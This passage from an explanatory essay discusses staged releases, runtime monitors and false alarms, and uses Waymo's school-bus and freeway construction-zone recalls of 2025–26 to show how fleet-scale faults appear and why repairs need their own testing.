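Developers can also release a system in stages, to a few users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from common faults, but early stages are too small to reveal rare ones. The system described earlier, which fails critically once in 20,000 uses, has a 5% chance of failing this way at least once in a first stage of 1,000 uses. In a stage of 100,000 uses the chance is 99%, but by then the system is already in wide use. Updates can introduce new faults, so developers need to repeat the stages for each version.

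A monitor can check for unfamiliar or risky conditions while the system is running. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose one for cars that park themselves. They start with a hazard, such as failing to see a pedestrian, and trace which conditions contribute to it, including light, fog, rain and speed. They then build a Bayesian network that combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. As the car drives, the network uses the measured conditions to calculate how much confidence to place in the car's object detector.

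Such a monitor can react only to conditions that someone chose to measure, and its limits may also be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine some limits automatically from simulations. For small sun angles, one of the resulting rules puts dim vehicle lighting inside the ODD and brighter lighting outside it, which may be an accident of the simulations.

Other monitors learn from the pool what normal inputs look like and flag anything that looks different. They can miss the same problems that a test set drawn from the pool misses. In the invented chest scan example, the mark stopped matching the diagnosis at the clinic, but every scan still looked ordinary, so a monitor trained on the same pool would have had nothing unusual to flag.

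Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of ordinary inputs. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be real, so people may start ignoring them. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

### The school-bus recall

In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began passing school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers must wait while a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

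The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road. According to Government Technology, the Austin district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked the company to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software treated it as blocking the bus. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change, so a test of either part alone might not have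 revealed the fault.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Monitoring of cars on the road picked it up only after the software was in wide use. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo wrote that the fix had passed validation but gave no details. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

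On 5 December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall. It said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and was a formal notice of the defect, since Waymo had already updated every affected car.

The violations continued, and by late January the Austin district had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of the later incidents, on 12 January, in which a fallback failed. A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", a mistake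 the software fix could not have prevented, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

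Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In mid-November the query was still open, and NHTSA had not found that the fix failed. The query could lead to a new or wider recall.

### What the incident counts can show

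The fix may have reduced failures even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the year after. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered isn't public either. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate the failure rate before or after the fix.

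Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. It is consistent with a real improvement but doesn't show that there was one. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, so citations can fall without a matching fall in violations. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

The case does show that a large fleet will meet situations that a small test fleet rarely meets. Suppose each car meets one stopped school bus a day and fails at one in 10,000. A single car would fail about once every 27 years, and a test fleet of 30 cars about once every 11 months. A fleet of 3,000 would fail about once every three days.

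It also shows why a repair needs its own test. Replaying the known incidents is a sensible start, but a repaired car that handled 12 replayed incidents correctly could still fail in up to 22% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. As after any fix, the developer also needs new cases. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the car would have to handle about 3,000 new, typical encounters with stopped buses without a failure. Some of these should test other ways of making the same mistake, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

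### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, several cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs or into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway driving in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. As with the school buses, the same mistake had more than one cause. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in some of the Bay Area cases the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, while in others it had failed to recognise the construction zone.

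Waymo later returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, again narrowing the conditions under which its cars operate.

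Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault when it filed the recalls.

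The evidence that a repair fell short is stronger here than in the school-bus case, because the California regulator judged that the problem had continued despite corrective actions. But it is unclear whether the November entries had the same causes as those in the spring. Construction zones vary widely in their signs, cones and lane layouts, so a repair that works for the known closures may fail at a new one.

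### Recalls and overall safety

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind the December recall, though NHTSA is separately investigating a January incident in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin. A fair comparison would need each group's rate of passing per encounter with a stopped bus.

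Waymo's good crash record over 271.3 million driverless miles doesn't show that its cars are safe around stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes. Very few of those miles involve a stopped school bus, and a car can pass many buses illegally before it hits a child. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only city streets.
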